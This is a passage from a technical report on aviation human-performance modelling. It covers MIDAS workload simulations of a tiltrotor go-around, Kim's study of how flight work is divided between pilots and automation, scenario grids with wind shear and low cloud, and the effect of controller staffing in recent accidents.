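The log of the automated run records how the pilot spends the other 20.1 seconds. Hearing the order and raising the power take 1.5 seconds each. The pilot then makes eight display checks in a row, which take 14.3 seconds: engine torque, airspeed, torque again, rate of climb, heading, nacelle position, airspeed again and rate of climb again. The "gear up" call adds 1.8 seconds because it interrupts the heading check, which the pilot then restarts. Moving the stick into the turn takes the last second.

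Two checks can't overlap, since each places a load of at least 4.0 on the visual channel. Any extra look at a display after the TO-GA press therefore lengthens the whole sequence. Trim corrections need no visual capacity, so they run alongside the checks and can wait a little without delaying the turn.

The table takes each added delay separately. The durations of the added checks are those of similar tasks in the study.

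| Added delay | Effect on the sequence | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| A trim correction waits 0.6 s longer | None; it runs alongside the checks | 2.5 s |
| The nacelles take 1 s longer to reach 75° | None; the pilot is still checking the heading | 2.5 s |
| The pilot reacts 1 s later to the order | 1 s longer | 1.5 s |
| The pilot reads the new modes after pressing TO-GA | 1.5 s longer | 1.0 s |
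| The pilot checks that the nacelles have started to move | 2.2 s longer | 0.3 s |
| The controller gives a new 3-second instruction during the checks | At least 3 s longer | None; at least 0.5 s late |

The last row assumes that the new instruction is as demanding as "go around", with a cognitive load of 4.6. The pilot can't process it while checking a display, and it takes priority. A message the pilot expects is much less demanding. The study assigns a load of only 1.2 to the copilot's confirmation that the gear is up, which the pilot listens to while checking the airspeed.

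Small delays also add up. A pilot who reacts a second late and then reads the modes has used exactly 2.5 seconds. These sums were done by hand, and rerunning the program might shift other tasks as well, but they show that even short delays could matter.

### What the pilot knew about the nacelles

Automation saved time partly by reducing how long the pilot spent checking what the nacelles were doing. In the manual run, the pilot looks at the nacelle position twice on the way to 75°, for a total of 5 seconds. In the automated run, the pilot looks once, for 2.2 seconds, and only after the nacelles should have stopped. Atencio and Banda count this as relief for the pilot, which is right as far as workload is concerned.

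Nobody measured whether the pilot knew what the nacelles would do, and this model could not have shown it because the data on its displays never changed. The simulated pilot spends 2.2 seconds "checking" the nacelle position and then moves on, so the timeline would have been the same if the nacelles had stuck at 80°.

A walkthrough of the same script would quickly reveal the issue. The pilot needs to know that pressing TO-GA will tilt the nacelles and make the nose drop, that the nacelles will stop at 75°, and that moving them on to 60° takes a separate switch. The thumbwheel and the automatic switch are on the same grip, so a pilot might well use both methods in service. The TO-GA button would then sometimes move the nacelles and sometimes not. The crew of the A319 with retracted flaps had a similar problem with the thrust levers.

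An analyst can put some of the missing work into the model. Goodman, Miller and Rusnock (2015), in *Incorporating Automation*, show how easily it gets left out. Their example is a tablet game in which the player steers coloured spaceships to matching planets, choosing which ship needs attention and then drawing its route. They wanted to hand the choice of ship to the computer, and they modelled the result in three ways:

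- **Direct reassignment.** They moved the choosing tasks from the player's list to the computer's. This looks like a large saving, but the player now has to draw a route without knowing which ship the computer chose or why.
- **Handover.** The computer marks the ship and shows the reason, for example with a coloured light, and the player reads it. The player does less than before but no longer follows the rest of the game.
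- **Supervision.** The player also keeps checking the whole screen, so as to notice if the computer chooses badly. The player now performs as many actions as in the fully manual game.

Goodman and colleagues drew up the task lists without calculating workloads or testing players, so their paper is an argument about how to build such models, but it applies directly to the tiltrotor. The automated version is somewhere between reassignment and handover, with the pilot checking once, at the end, that the nacelles have arrived. If the pilot also checks that they have started to move, as a supervisor would, the margin falls to 0.3 seconds.

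Giving the pilot the information by ear would not easily solve the problem, because the cognitive channel is already full when the pilot presses TO-GA. Atencio and Banda's suggestion to use sound is generally sensible, but it is meant for when the visual channel is overloaded. Even a routine spoken message, at 1.2, would raise the total from 6.8 to 8.0, and the pilot would have to stop doing something else. A better moment for the message would be a second or two later, after the gear call.

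### How far to trust the numbers

The loads are the obvious weak point because they are experts' judgements, mostly about a military helicopter, and a small change in one can decide whether a task fits under 7.0. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2011) tried to address this weakness for a later version of MIDAS in *A Methodical Approach for Developing Valid Human Performance Models*. They modelled a Boeing 777 approach and landing at Dallas Fort Worth, then had eight airline pilots step through it in two full-day sessions.

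The model had 74 pilot tasks, and the pilots found 12 that Gore and colleagues should remove, reorder or add. They also rated the loads of 39 tasks. In the model, setting a speed counted as an ordinary button push, with a load of 2.2 on the hands, but the pilots rated it 5.0. Gore and colleagues corrected the model. The difference matters for go-arounds because the pilot monitoring often has to set a new altitude or heading on the same kind of panel.

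The paper also reports that the pilots' ratings agreed with three of the older helicopter values, including the one for a button push. The evidence for the button push is doubtful, because the paper gives nearly the same test statistics for pushing a button as for tuning a radio, yet calls the first difference insignificant and the second significant. At least one of the two results must contain a mistake.

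Gore and colleagues then compared the corrected model's output with data from real pilots. Predicted workload followed the ratings of three pilots in an earlier simulator study (r² = 0.63), but was too high for the landing. Predicted gaze closely followed the average of three other studies (r² = 0.96). However, each r² rests on only three points, which can fall near a line by chance. The points were three phases of flight for workload and three places to look for gaze. The comparison also covers a normal landing, so it only indirectly supports the predictions for the tiltrotor's go-around.

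An analyst can adjust a workload model until its output matches the data, even if it has the pilot doing the wrong tasks in the wrong order. Such a model will fail as soon as the design changes, so the task list and the loads were checked before the results.

The fixed limit is harder to defend. Real pilots who reach 100% slow down, switch back and forth, or do both tasks badly, rather than cleanly stopping one. The 1998 version of MIDAS represents none of these responses. Atencio and Banda acknowledge this but reply that the program still shows where trouble is likely, so that an expert can judge what a pilot would do there. They propose lifting the limit to see how far above 7.0 the load would go, and for how long. They also propose making the simulated pilot perform worse when overloaded.

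The usefulness of an overload "red-line" was still open to question in 1992, and Sarno and Wickens examined it in *Predictive Workload Models and Multiple-Task Performance* when they tested the four-channel method and two rivals against people's performance in a laboratory. Simple addition is also a simplification because it treats the four channels as separate, whereas Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, predicts overload from how far the tasks compete for the same mental resources.

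The tiltrotor study also estimates workload only for the pilot. The copilot speaks on cue, and the pilot can't ask anyone to repeat a message, although most of the BEA's crews did. Hand flying in the study adds a steady load and never goes wrong. Atencio and Banda list crew coordination and fuller communication as future work.

Most of these errors affect both versions in much the same way, and the manual version takes longer mainly because it has more steps, which doesn't depend on anyone's rating scale. The finding that automation is quicker is therefore still fairly safe, but the estimate that it leaves 2.5 seconds is too unreliable for a team to base any certification on.

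### Newer tools

Tyler (1998) already described a rebuilt MIDAS with a substantially different model of the human, designed to fit experimental data better. Gore and colleagues used MIDAS v5, which can represent a two-pilot crew and splits the old channels further, for example by giving speech its own channel and separating fine hand movements from large ones. Their landing model has more than 970 tasks, including those of the controllers and the environment, and they ran it ten times to allow for random variation.

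The more important change is that the program now simulates what the pilot looks at and remembers. It calculates where the pilot looks from how conspicuous an item is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often it changes and how much it matters. The item is then undetected, detected or comprehended, depending on how long the pilot looks and how easy it is to see. The pilot's memory of the item fades with time. A team could use this to estimate whether a pilot would see V/S replace OP CLB before the box around it disappears, but a pilot who comprehends the code may still not predict that the aircraft won't level off.

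NASA published the software's training documentation as *The Man-Machine Integration Design and Analysis System (MIDAS) Software Training Documentation* (Gore, 2016). Gore's team at NASA Ames also used MIDAS to try out different divisions of work in *A Validated Set of MIDAS V5 Task Network Model Scenarios*, which covers approaches and landings where something goes wrong. Goodman and colleagues used IMPRINT, a US Army tool that also estimates workload from a network of tasks. *Comprehensive Modeling and Evaluation of Workload in Driving Simulation* applies the four-channel method to driving and compares the scores with measurements of drivers' eyes, which might eventually give the loads a firmer basis than expert opinion.

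*Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) covers models of workload, situation awareness and pilots' interaction with automation in separate sections, each with its own validation statistics.

For an airliner's go-around, a team could enter version B of the script for both pilots, using loads from airline pilots. The script would include every look the four questions require: reading the modes after TO-GA, comparing the panel altitude with the current one, and checking that the aircraft has begun to level off. If those looks don't fit before 2,500 feet, checking the display takes more time than the crew has, and the designers can change it before building a simulator. If they fit, pilots still have to choose to look, and few of the BEA's crews kept reading the mode display.

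## Adding bad weather and late or changed instructions

The go-around script has so far had good weather and one changed instruction. To find out how much more difficulty a design can handle, a team has to make the script harder. If the team added gusts, low cloud and a late instruction all at once and the crew lost track of the automation, nobody could tell which of the three caused the problem, or whether the crew would have managed with half as much wind.

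The team learns more by raising one factor in steps, with the others held constant, until the design fails. It then returns to the easy script and does the same with the next factor. After testing each factor alone, it combines them, starting at levels where the design passed in the separate tests. The team must decide what counts as passing before the first run. For a mode display, a sensible standard is that the crew can answer the four questions early enough to act on the answers.

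### An arrival into Los Angeles

For her 2011 thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Model-based metrics of human-automation function allocation in complex work environments*, So Young Kim built a simulation that makes a flight harder in this way. She worked with Amy Pritchett and Karen Feigh. Johnson reported the experiment to NASA in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*.

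The simulated aircraft is a Boeing 747-400 on a published arrival into Los Angeles. The flight starts in cruise at 31,000 feet and ends about 28 minutes later, just before touchdown, so it stops before any go-around. But an aircraft that starts its descent late tends to reach the runway high and fast, as the A319 did, and may then have to go around.

Kim's software, Work Models that Compute, describes the flight as a set of actions, each of which reads or changes some value. For example, the pilot enters a target airspeed, and the autothrottle reads that target and changes the actual airspeed. Every action has an owner, a duration and a next due time. The program sorts the actions by due time, runs the first one, gives it a new due time and puts it back in the list.

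The due times can depend on what the aircraft is doing. A careful pilot's next look at progress along the route is due after:

time to next check = distance to the next waypoint ÷ maximum airspeed

The checks therefore come closer together as the aircraft nears the waypoint. A static list of who does what would not show this. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) points out that many important features of a division of work appear only in its detailed timing.

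Pilots have to enter a target airspeed only because they share the job with the automation. Kim's team calls this kind of work teamwork, as opposed to the taskwork of flying. Pritchett observes in *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck* that adding a team member, human or automatic, can increase the total work even if each member has less to do.

### Four divisions of work and three kinds of pilot

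The experiment compares four ways of dividing work between the pilot and the automation, called function allocations. In all four, the pilot handles the flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and checklists, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces, so the pilot does not fly by hand even in the "mostly manual" allocation.

| Division | Controller's instructions | Descent | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
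| Highly automated | Go straight to the flight management system by data link; the pilot confirms them | Flight management system | Flight management system |
| Mostly automated | The pilot receives them and programs the system | Flight management system | Flight management system |
| Mixed | The pilot receives them | The pilot sets targets on the panel | Flight management system |
| Mostly manual | The pilot receives them | The pilot sets targets on the panel | The pilot sets targets on the panel |

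The simulated pilot has one of three styles and keeps it for the whole flight:

- **Opportunistic.** The pilot does what is immediately necessary and monitors little besides altitude and descent speed.
- **Tactical.** The pilot also scans the other instruments at regular intervals and checks that the automation has accepted each change.
- **Strategic.** The pilot tries to anticipate what will be needed and times the checks accordingly. If the descent clearance is overdue, this pilot slows the aircraft a little while waiting.

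The pilot can perform at most 3, 7 or 50 actions at once. The pilot never reaches the limit of 50, so that setting shows what the work would demand of someone with unlimited capacity. Every action counts equally toward the limit, whereas the four-channel workload method rates how demanding each task is. When the work requires more actions than the limit allows, the pilot delays or interrupts the least important ones, which usually include monitoring, and returns to them later.

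### Three ways to make the flight harder

Besides a normal flight, the experiment has three harder scenarios, each in three versions. In the late-descent scenario, the aircraft should start down 300 seconds into the flight, but the controller, perhaps busy or short-staffed, doesn't clear it to descend until 430, 450 or 500 seconds. In the tailwind scenario, the aircraft meets an unexpected tailwind of 30, 50 or 80 knots between 20,000 and 12,000 feet. In the re-routing scenario, the controller sends the aircraft directly to a waypoint further along, which cancels the altitude restrictions in between. The re-routings differ in time and place, but none is clearly harder than another.

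With four divisions, three styles, three limits and ten versions of the flight, the experiment comes to 360 runs.

A short calculation shows how quickly the late descent gets harder. The aircraft has to cross a waypoint called GRAMM at 19,000 feet, 12,000 feet below its cruising altitude, and normally gets there at about 650 seconds. If it keeps to that schedule, it must descend at these average rates:

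| Descent begins | Time left before GRAMM | Average descent rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 s (on time) | 350 s | 2,060 ft/min |
| 430 s | 220 s | 3,270 ft/min |
| 450 s | 200 s | 3,600 ft/min |
| 500 s | 150 s | 4,800 ft/min |

The same extra delay adds more difficulty the later it comes. Waiting from 430 to 450 seconds adds about 330 feet a minute, while waiting from 480 to 500 adds about 565. A team that tests delays at equal intervals may skip the point where its design fails.

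Kim's steps probably start too late to find that point. In the descent profiles Johnson plots, the aircraft already misses one altitude restriction when the clearance comes at 430 seconds, two at 450 and three at 500. A team looking for the limit would also need steps between 300 and 430 seconds, where the aircraft goes from meeting the restrictions easily to just missing one. Johnson's charts of the results also average the three versions of each scenario. That suits an experiment meant to test the measures, but a designer would want each step plotted separately.

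### How much the pilot had to do

The project scores each division of work on eight measures: workload, how well each party's jobs fit together, mismatches between responsibility and authority, interruptions, the automation's limits, the pilot's freedom to adapt, predictability, and performance. The table gives the averages for five of them. The first row comes from runs with the limit of 50.

| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
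|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions that belong wholly to one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Procedures the automation interrupts, per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Late descent: time more than 400 ft off the planned path | 621 s | 650 s | 435 s | 435 s |

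The pilot has the most to do in the mixed division, because it combines the panel settings of the manual division with the monitoring of the automated ones. Taking one job away from a pilot can therefore make the pilot busier. In the two automated divisions, the pilot's remaining work is mostly monitoring.

Johnson goes further and concludes, on weaker evidence, that automation changed the nature of the work without reducing the total. The mostly manual division required 42% more actions than the highly automated one, but Johnson discounts the difference because it was not statistically significant. Much of the variation in action counts comes from pooling three very different pilot styles, which the team chose, so the test is little help in judging whether a particular pilot would have less to do. Johnson argues more convincingly that the actions left to the pilot in the automated divisions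 take longer, which narrows the gap in workload.

The project also recorded workload spikes and saturation. A spike occurs when demands exceed the pilot's limit, while saturation also accounts for how long the excess lasts and how many tasks it involves. Saturation was worst for a strategic pilot in the mixed division. It was much lower with a limit of 7 than with a limit of 3, and it could not occur with a limit of 50.

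A saturated pilot dropped monitoring first. This did the most harm in the automated divisions, where the pilot keeps track of the flight mainly by monitoring. In the mixed and mostly manual divisions, a limit of 3 also cut into flying tasks and panel settings. A saturated pilot in an automated cockpit might look fine to an observer, since all the visible jobs would still get done.

Surprisingly, the harder scenarios did not give the pilot more to do overall. Re-routing required extra programming, but the shortcut took the aircraft past fewer waypoints, which saved about as much work. Johnson warns that the model doesn't include everything a pilot might do in response to these events. Still, a designer who only counted actions would have concluded that little had gone wrong, even though the aircraft was missing its altitudes.

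### Which division coped with what

The two divisions that use the panel for the descent missed fewer altitude restrictions when the clearance was late, and the two automated divisions missed fewer in the tailwind. No division missed the fewest overall.

When the clearance is late, the pilot needs one steep descent. When using the panel, the pilot works out the descent rate and sets it. The flight management system caps the rate at a preset limit, which is usually below what the aircraft can do. A pilot can raise this limit, but the model assumes the pilot doesn't notice it.

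Kim's team assumed that pilots would overlook the limit, to represent how hard the automation is to understand, and used the simulation to work out the consequences. The result is therefore not evidence that pilots would overlook it. In a paper walkthrough, reviewers would ask whether the display shows the limit, and if it doesn't, the simulation helps them judge how serious the omission is. A designer could also rerun the flight with a pilot who sees the limit and raises it. If the automated divisions then did as well as the others, the display would need fixing and the division of work could stay as it is.

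The tailwind instead requires many small corrections, which the flight management system makes continuously. In the other two divisions, a strategic pilot checks the vertical path every 15 seconds, or every 2 seconds once the error exceeds 50 feet. A tactical pilot checks once a minute, and an opportunistic pilot neglects the vertical path.

A strategic pilot should therefore have done best in the wind. This was true in the mixed division, but in the mostly manual division the strategic pilot did worst. Johnson's likely explanation is that the wind brought the aircraft to its cleared altitude early, where it levelled off and waited for the next clearance. By the time the clearance came, the aircraft was too close to the next waypoint to descend in time. The simulated controller gave clearances at fixed times (450 seconds, 570 seconds and so on), regardless of the aircraft's position. A real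 controller would probably have noticed the problem. The go-around script avoids it by giving the second instruction when the aircraft reaches a set height.

The strategic style did help when the clearance was late and the flight management system was flying the descent. Pilots who had slowed down while they waited missed significantly fewer restrictions.

These results also show why scenarios have to combine factors. The automated divisions do better in wind and the others do better after a late clearance, but no flight in the experiment has both. A late clearance and an 80-knot tailwind could easily occur on the same day, and we can't work out from the separate results which division would do best then.

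### The measures closest to being informed

Two of the eight measures closely resemble the four questions. One is the share of the pilot's actions that the pilot could not have predicted. The pilot may be unable to predict the action itself, such as entering an unexpected route, or only its timing, such as responding to a clearance that the pilot knew would come at some point.

The share was lower in the two divisions that use the panel. It was highest for the opportunistic style, lower for the tactical style and lowest for the strategic style. It was also significantly higher with a limit of 3 than with 7 or 50. Johnson suggests that pilots who plan ahead do things at the right time and don't have to redo them later. The finding about the manual divisions also fits a 2007 study by Miller and Parasuraman, in which people could predict more when they were given more of the work.

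The share of unpredictable actions can also change simply because pilots perform more or fewer planned actions. Suppose 60 actions in a flight are unpredictable. If the pilot performs 400 actions altogether, the share is 15%. If a more careful pilot adds 200 planned checks, the share falls to 10%, although 60 actions are still unpredictable. A pilot with a limit of 3 drops planned checks, which raises the share again. A team should therefore report the number of unpredictable actions along with the percentage.

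The percentage also gives little weight to the rarest surprises. Almost all the actions that were unpredictable in kind came from the re-routing scenario, and even there they were few compared with actions unpredictable only in timing. One unexpected route among several hundred actions barely changes the percentage, though it may be the event most likely to confuse the crew.

Above all, the measure covers what the pilot has to do but not what the automation does. In version B of the go-around script, V/S replaces OP CLB when the pilot sets the altitude too late. This mode change would count as unpredictable only if the pilot later had to respond to it. To adapt the measure, a team could also list the automation's mode changes and mark which ones a pilot could have predicted from the display.

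The other measure is how long the automation spends outside the conditions it can handle. The project counts the time the aircraft spends well off its target speed or more than 400 feet off its planned vertical path, and the time when it would need a steeper descent than the limit allows. The time needing too steep a descent averaged 172 seconds in the highly automated division, 177 in the mostly automated, 109 in the mixed and 74 in the mostly manual.

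These four numbers are not directly comparable because the limit in the automated divisions is the rate programmed into the flight management system, while in the other two it is the most the aircraft can physically do. The automated divisions also exceeded their limit in the normal flight, so a designer should subtract the normal-flight figure before attributing any excess to the late clearance.

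The measure is more helpful as a guide to where to look, because ten seconds outside the limits with no indication may be worse than a minute with a clear one. The crew needs to know whenever the automation can't do what it has been told, and why. A team could go through the seconds outside the limits one by one and check what the display shows.

The pilot also has to monitor any function where responsibility and authority are mismatched, meaning that the automation performs it but the pilot answers for the result. The highly automated division has three such functions: the route, the vertical path and the controller's messages. The opportunistic pilot dropped all of this monitoring, and even the strategic pilot dropped some under a tight limit. Johnson adds that no current cockpit interface properly supports an opportunistic pilot managing the flight path, because the information is spread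 over several displays. A pilot under pressure in bad conditions may well work opportunistically, and a design that informs only a strategic pilot would then fail.

### Wind, cloud and a wrong mode

The weather in Kim's scenario is a tailwind high above the airport. *Evaluating NextGen Closely Space Parallel Operations Concepts with Validated Human Performance Models* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2011) models weather much nearer the ground, using the MIDAS software. In the procedure it studies, two aircraft land on parallel runways 750 feet apart, and automation keeps one 12 seconds behind the other. The crew has an extra display that shows the other aircraft's wake.

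They ran the approach in two versions. In one, the cloud base is at 800 feet and the pilot flies by hand from 650 feet. In the other, the cloud base is at 200 feet and the aircraft lands itself. They then added four events, drawn from pilots' suggestions, incident reports and earlier research, and ran each version ten times.

In one event, the mode display shows a wrong mode, and the pilot flying has to notice and press the TOGA button. The simulated pilot took 7.5 seconds on average with the higher cloud base and 5.1 seconds with the lower one. Worse weather made the wrong mode easier to notice because pilots keep looking at the instruments while in cloud and start looking at the runway once they come out of it.

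The effect was the opposite for a vehicle or aircraft on the runway. If another aircraft taxied onto the runway when the simulated crew was at 500 feet, a 200-foot cloud base hid it from them for about 22 seconds. In three of the ten trials, the pilot didn't spot the traffic in time to start a go-around. Gore and colleagues averaged the detection times from only the other seven, so the averages look better than they would for all ten.

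The two versions differ in both cloud and automation, so the quicker detection might come from the low cloud, the autopilot, or both. Changing one factor at a time avoids this problem. A third version, with low cloud and hand flying down to a few hundred feet, would have helped separate the two causes. The difference was also significant only at the looser 10% threshold that Gore and colleagues adopted for this early work.

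In high wind, the pilot spent 26.6% of the final descent looking outside, up from 21.1%. With the higher cloud base, some of the extra time came from the navigation display, which shows the other aircraft and its wake. With the lower cloud base and automatic landing, it seems to have come mostly from less important displays. But Gore and colleagues represented wind by making hand flying more demanding and by raising the chance that the pilot would look outside and at the flight displays, so the increase is partly a result of how they modeled wind.

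### A grid for the go-around

The same approach works for the go-around script, with wind shear, low cloud and a changed missed-approach route as the three factors. The grid below illustrates this with rounded, assumed numbers for the imaginary airport.

Wind shear is an abrupt change in the wind over a short distance. Here the headwind grows as the aircraft climbs. The airspeed rises, SRS raises the nose to hold its target speed, and the climb rate increases from 3,600 to 4,500 feet a minute. The low cloud has a base at 300 feet, so the crew loses sight of the ground soon after starting the climb. The controller changes the route as the aircraft passes either 500 or 1,000 feet, telling the crew to turn left and climb no higher than 2,500 feet instead of the published 4,000.

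The crew must set 2,500 on the panel before the aircraft gets there, so the time available is at most:

time available = (2,500 − height at the call) ÷ rate of climb

| Run | Wind shear | Cloud base | New route given at | Time to set 2,500 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No cloud | Not given | – |
| 2 | Growing headwind | No cloud | Not given | – |
| 3 | None | 300 ft | Not given | – |
| 4 | None | No cloud | 500 ft | 33 s |
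| 5 | None | No cloud | 1,000 ft | 25 s |
| 6 | Growing headwind | No cloud | 500 ft | 27 s |
| 7 | Growing headwind | No cloud | 1,000 ft | 20 s |
| 8 | Growing headwind | 300 ft | 1,000 ft | 20 s |

The crews in the BEA's simulators took between 20 and 41 seconds to set a new altitude. The slowest would be late even in run 4. A crew that needs 23 seconds would manage the later call alone (run 5) and the wind shear alone (run 6), but not the two together (run 7). Someone could predict that failure from runs 5 and 6 only by adding the effects of the two factors.

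The formula also gives the height by which a crew must get the call. A crew that needs 20 seconds must get it by 1,300 feet without wind shear and by 1,000 feet with it. A team could take these heights to the people who write controllers' procedures, since no change to the display will help a crew that gets the instruction too late to enter it.

Low cloud comes last in the combinations because it doesn't change the arithmetic, but it does change what the reviewers ask. In run 3, they ask what on the display would contradict a false feeling that the nose is rising too far. In run 2, they ask whether the crew can tell why the nose really is rising when the display shows SRS throughout. Both questions apply in run 8, where the nose is rising for a real reason, the pilots can't see outside, and the pilot monitoring is looking at the panel.

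Different kinds of bad weather also affect the crew differently. If the headwind suddenly dropped instead, SRS would lower the nose and the climb would slow down. The crew would have longer to set the altitude, but less speed to spare. The reviewers should treat the two kinds of shear as separate factors and follow the aircraft's wind-shear procedure in each, because it may require the crew to leave the flaps and gear as they are until the aircraft is clear of the shear.

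The team could then run the whole grid with a different division of work. If the controller's new altitude went straight to the panel by data link, as instructions do in Kim's highly automated division, most of the delay in setting it would disappear, and the timing in runs 5 to 8 would be much easier. But because the pilot monitoring would no longer turn the knob, the crew would have to notice that the altitude had changed from 4,000 to 2,500. The reviewers would need to inspect that change as carefully as any change of mode.

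### How far to trust a modelled pilot

Kim's team tested its model of the aircraft and autopilot in earlier studies with real pilots, but the experiment doesn't compare the simulated pilot with real ones. When Johnson says the measures are validated, he means they picked up problems already known from earlier research, such as automation that adds monitoring. That is a reasonable first test, but it doesn't show whether a real crew would miss the same restrictions.

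The simulated pilot is also too reliable in some ways. It hears each instruction correctly the first time, sets the right number, and always returns to an interrupted task. The BEA's crews did none of these reliably. Johnson says the next things to add are forgetting and mid-flight switches between styles. Success in the simulation is provisional until it includes them.

Gore and colleagues compared their model of a normal landing with real crews. In their longer report, the model's match with pilots' workload ratings ranged from r² = 0.93 for physical effort to 0.24 for average cognitive effort, though each figure rests on only three data points. The weak cognitive match is a concern here because understanding the automation is cognitive work. No comparison covers the high wind, the wrong mode or the traffic on the runway.

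Another check is whether a simulation can reproduce a surprise that real pilots had. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2014) tried this with the Tarom flight 381 incident. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation*, the later version of their study, they report that both simulation and model checking found the surprise, and that the simulation also found others in the same logic. This is encouraging, but they knew about the incident when they chose it, and one case can't show how many surprises such a simulation would miss.

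The most useful missing comparison would be with real crews flying the same graded scenarios. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) says that teams can take the eight measures from realistic simulator sessions or actual operations as well as from a model. It also advises looking at the measures together, because improving one may worsen another. Without repeating all 360 runs, a team could choose two steps on either side of the point where the model predicts trouble and see whether crews start to fail there too.

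Agreement on how the designs rank would matter more than agreement on the exact numbers. Continuous correction handles a tailwind better than a check once a minute because it corrects more often, and this finding will probably hold for real pilots. The size of the advantage depends on the checking intervals Kim's team chose, so a designer should measure those intervals in real crews before relying on the figure.

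## Running the scenario with too few controllers

In every version of the go-around script so far, the controller has had nothing else to do. Real tower controllers handle several aircraft at once, and many towers are short of staff. To add a staff shortage to the script, a team first has to know what controllers do during a go-around.

### The go-around from the tower

The tower controller is responsible for the runway and every aircraft landing or taking off. The ground controller directs traffic on the taxiways, and a supervisor decides who works which position. An approach controller, often in another building, lines up arriving aircraft and hands them to the tower a few miles out.

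On a busy runway used for both arrivals and departures, the tower controller fits each take-off between two landings. The arriving aircraft are only 4 or 5 nautical miles apart, so the next one is already close when the departing aircraft starts to roll. If that arrival goes around, two aircraft are climbing away from the same runway, and the one behind may be faster.

In 2023, Beller, Özer and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, described how five controllers handled this situation in a simulation for the European research programme SESAR. They used Munich's procedures, in which the go-around route and the departure route both turn left and conflict. The controller has to:

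1. Notice the go-around, or hear about it from the crew. In cloud this can take a while, because pilots fly first and talk last.
2. Turn the aircraft that is going around onto a new heading.
3. Tell the departing aircraft to keep straight on instead of making its planned turn.
4. Call the next controller, who is expecting both aircraft on their published routes.

An approach controller describes the other end of such a call in NATS's *Why a go-around is nothing to fear*. The tower rings on a priority line, the two controllers agree who will do what, and the approach controller finds the aircraft a new place in the queue. If wind shear caused the go-around, the approach controller also has to warn other pilots.

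The tower controller can't leave the two crews to avoid each other on their own. If nobody can keep the aircraft apart by eye, the FAA requires controllers to issue instructions that separate them.

The Australian accident investigation agency ATSB's report *Separation occurrence involving Boeing 737, VH-VZM, and Boeing 737, VH-VZW* (2024) describes a delayed go-around order at Sydney. One evening in April 2023, a Qantas 737 was starting its take-off with another close behind it on approach. The tower controller saw that the gap was too small and called the second crew to order a go-around, but at that moment the supervisor mistakenly said "wait". The controller told the crew to continue, then gave the go-around order 12 seconds later than intended.

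Four seconds after ordering the go-around, the controller told the crew to turn left onto heading 090 when passing 2,100 feet. At night, Sydney's controllers were not allowed to turn an aircraft below that height. The published go-around had a left turn at 600 feet, but the crew thought the new instruction had replaced it, so they flew straight on. The captain of the departing aircraft had heard the go-around order and expected the other aircraft to make the published turn. The two came within 0.8 nautical miles and 330 feet of each other.

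The crew knew what their aircraft was doing but misunderstood what the controller wanted, so even a perfect mode display would not have prevented this. The tower had eight people on duty and was not short-staffed. A team can still use the case to examine the effects of a 12-second delay and one ambiguous sentence, and then ask whether short staffing makes either more likely.

### When one controller covers two positions

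Detailed recordings from two recent American accidents show a controller doing two jobs. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington as the airliner came in to land, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, work normally split between two positions at busy times.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the analysis of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Homendy chairs. In the last two minutes before the collision, the controller and the aircraft on his frequency made 29 transmissions, or about one every four seconds. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier with ten aircraft, and now he had twelve. The crew of an inbound airliner took about a minute and a half to get through, on their third call, because other transmissions clashed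 with the first two.

The helicopter crew also missed part of what the controller told them. Because of poor reception, they didn't hear the word "circling" in his first warning about the airliner. If they had, they might have realized that it was about to turn. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The controller's workload didn't cause either of these communication failures, but a less busy controller might have had time to notice that the crew had misunderstood the situation.

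If the positions had been separate, one controller would have handled seven aeroplanes and the other five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that combining the positions increased the controller's workload and reduced his situation awareness. Its official finding of cause includes this workload, the failure to deal with the risks of the helicopter routes, and too much reliance on pilots to avoid each other by eye.

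The tower was below its target staffing, but enough people were there on the night of the accident to work the positions separately, and the supervisor had not split them. The accident is therefore not evidence about a shortage as such. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, and the rules on breaks did not cover supervisors. Some controllers told investigators that they preferred the combined position because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

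The AAIB's *Report on an incident near London Heathrow Airport* (1997) describes a go-around in which the arrivals controller had to ask the departures controller beside him about the aircraft taking off. One person doing both jobs would know about both aircraft without asking, but would have less time to watch either.

The second accident happened at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 22 March 2026, when a landing regional jet hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), two controllers were in the tower, the number on the night schedule. The ground controller, who was also in charge of the shift, was dealing with an emergency at a terminal, so the tower controller was speaking on both frequencies.

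The fire crews' first call coincided with another transmission, and the controller didn't clear them to cross the runway until 77 seconds later. The jet was then 130 feet above the ground, and the same controller had cleared it to land two minutes earlier. Eight seconds after clearing the trucks, the controller gave another aircraft a taxi instruction and then told the leading truck to stop. The truck kept going and reached the runway about ten seconds later.

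The NTSB's timeline contains no order to go around. But about 13 seconds before touchdown, the jet's voice recorder picked up the clearance to cross, so the crew had a warning if they were able to take it in. A script that always starts with the controller's order leaves this situation out, so a short-staffed version should include a run in which the order never comes and the pilots have to decide whether to go around from what they overhear.

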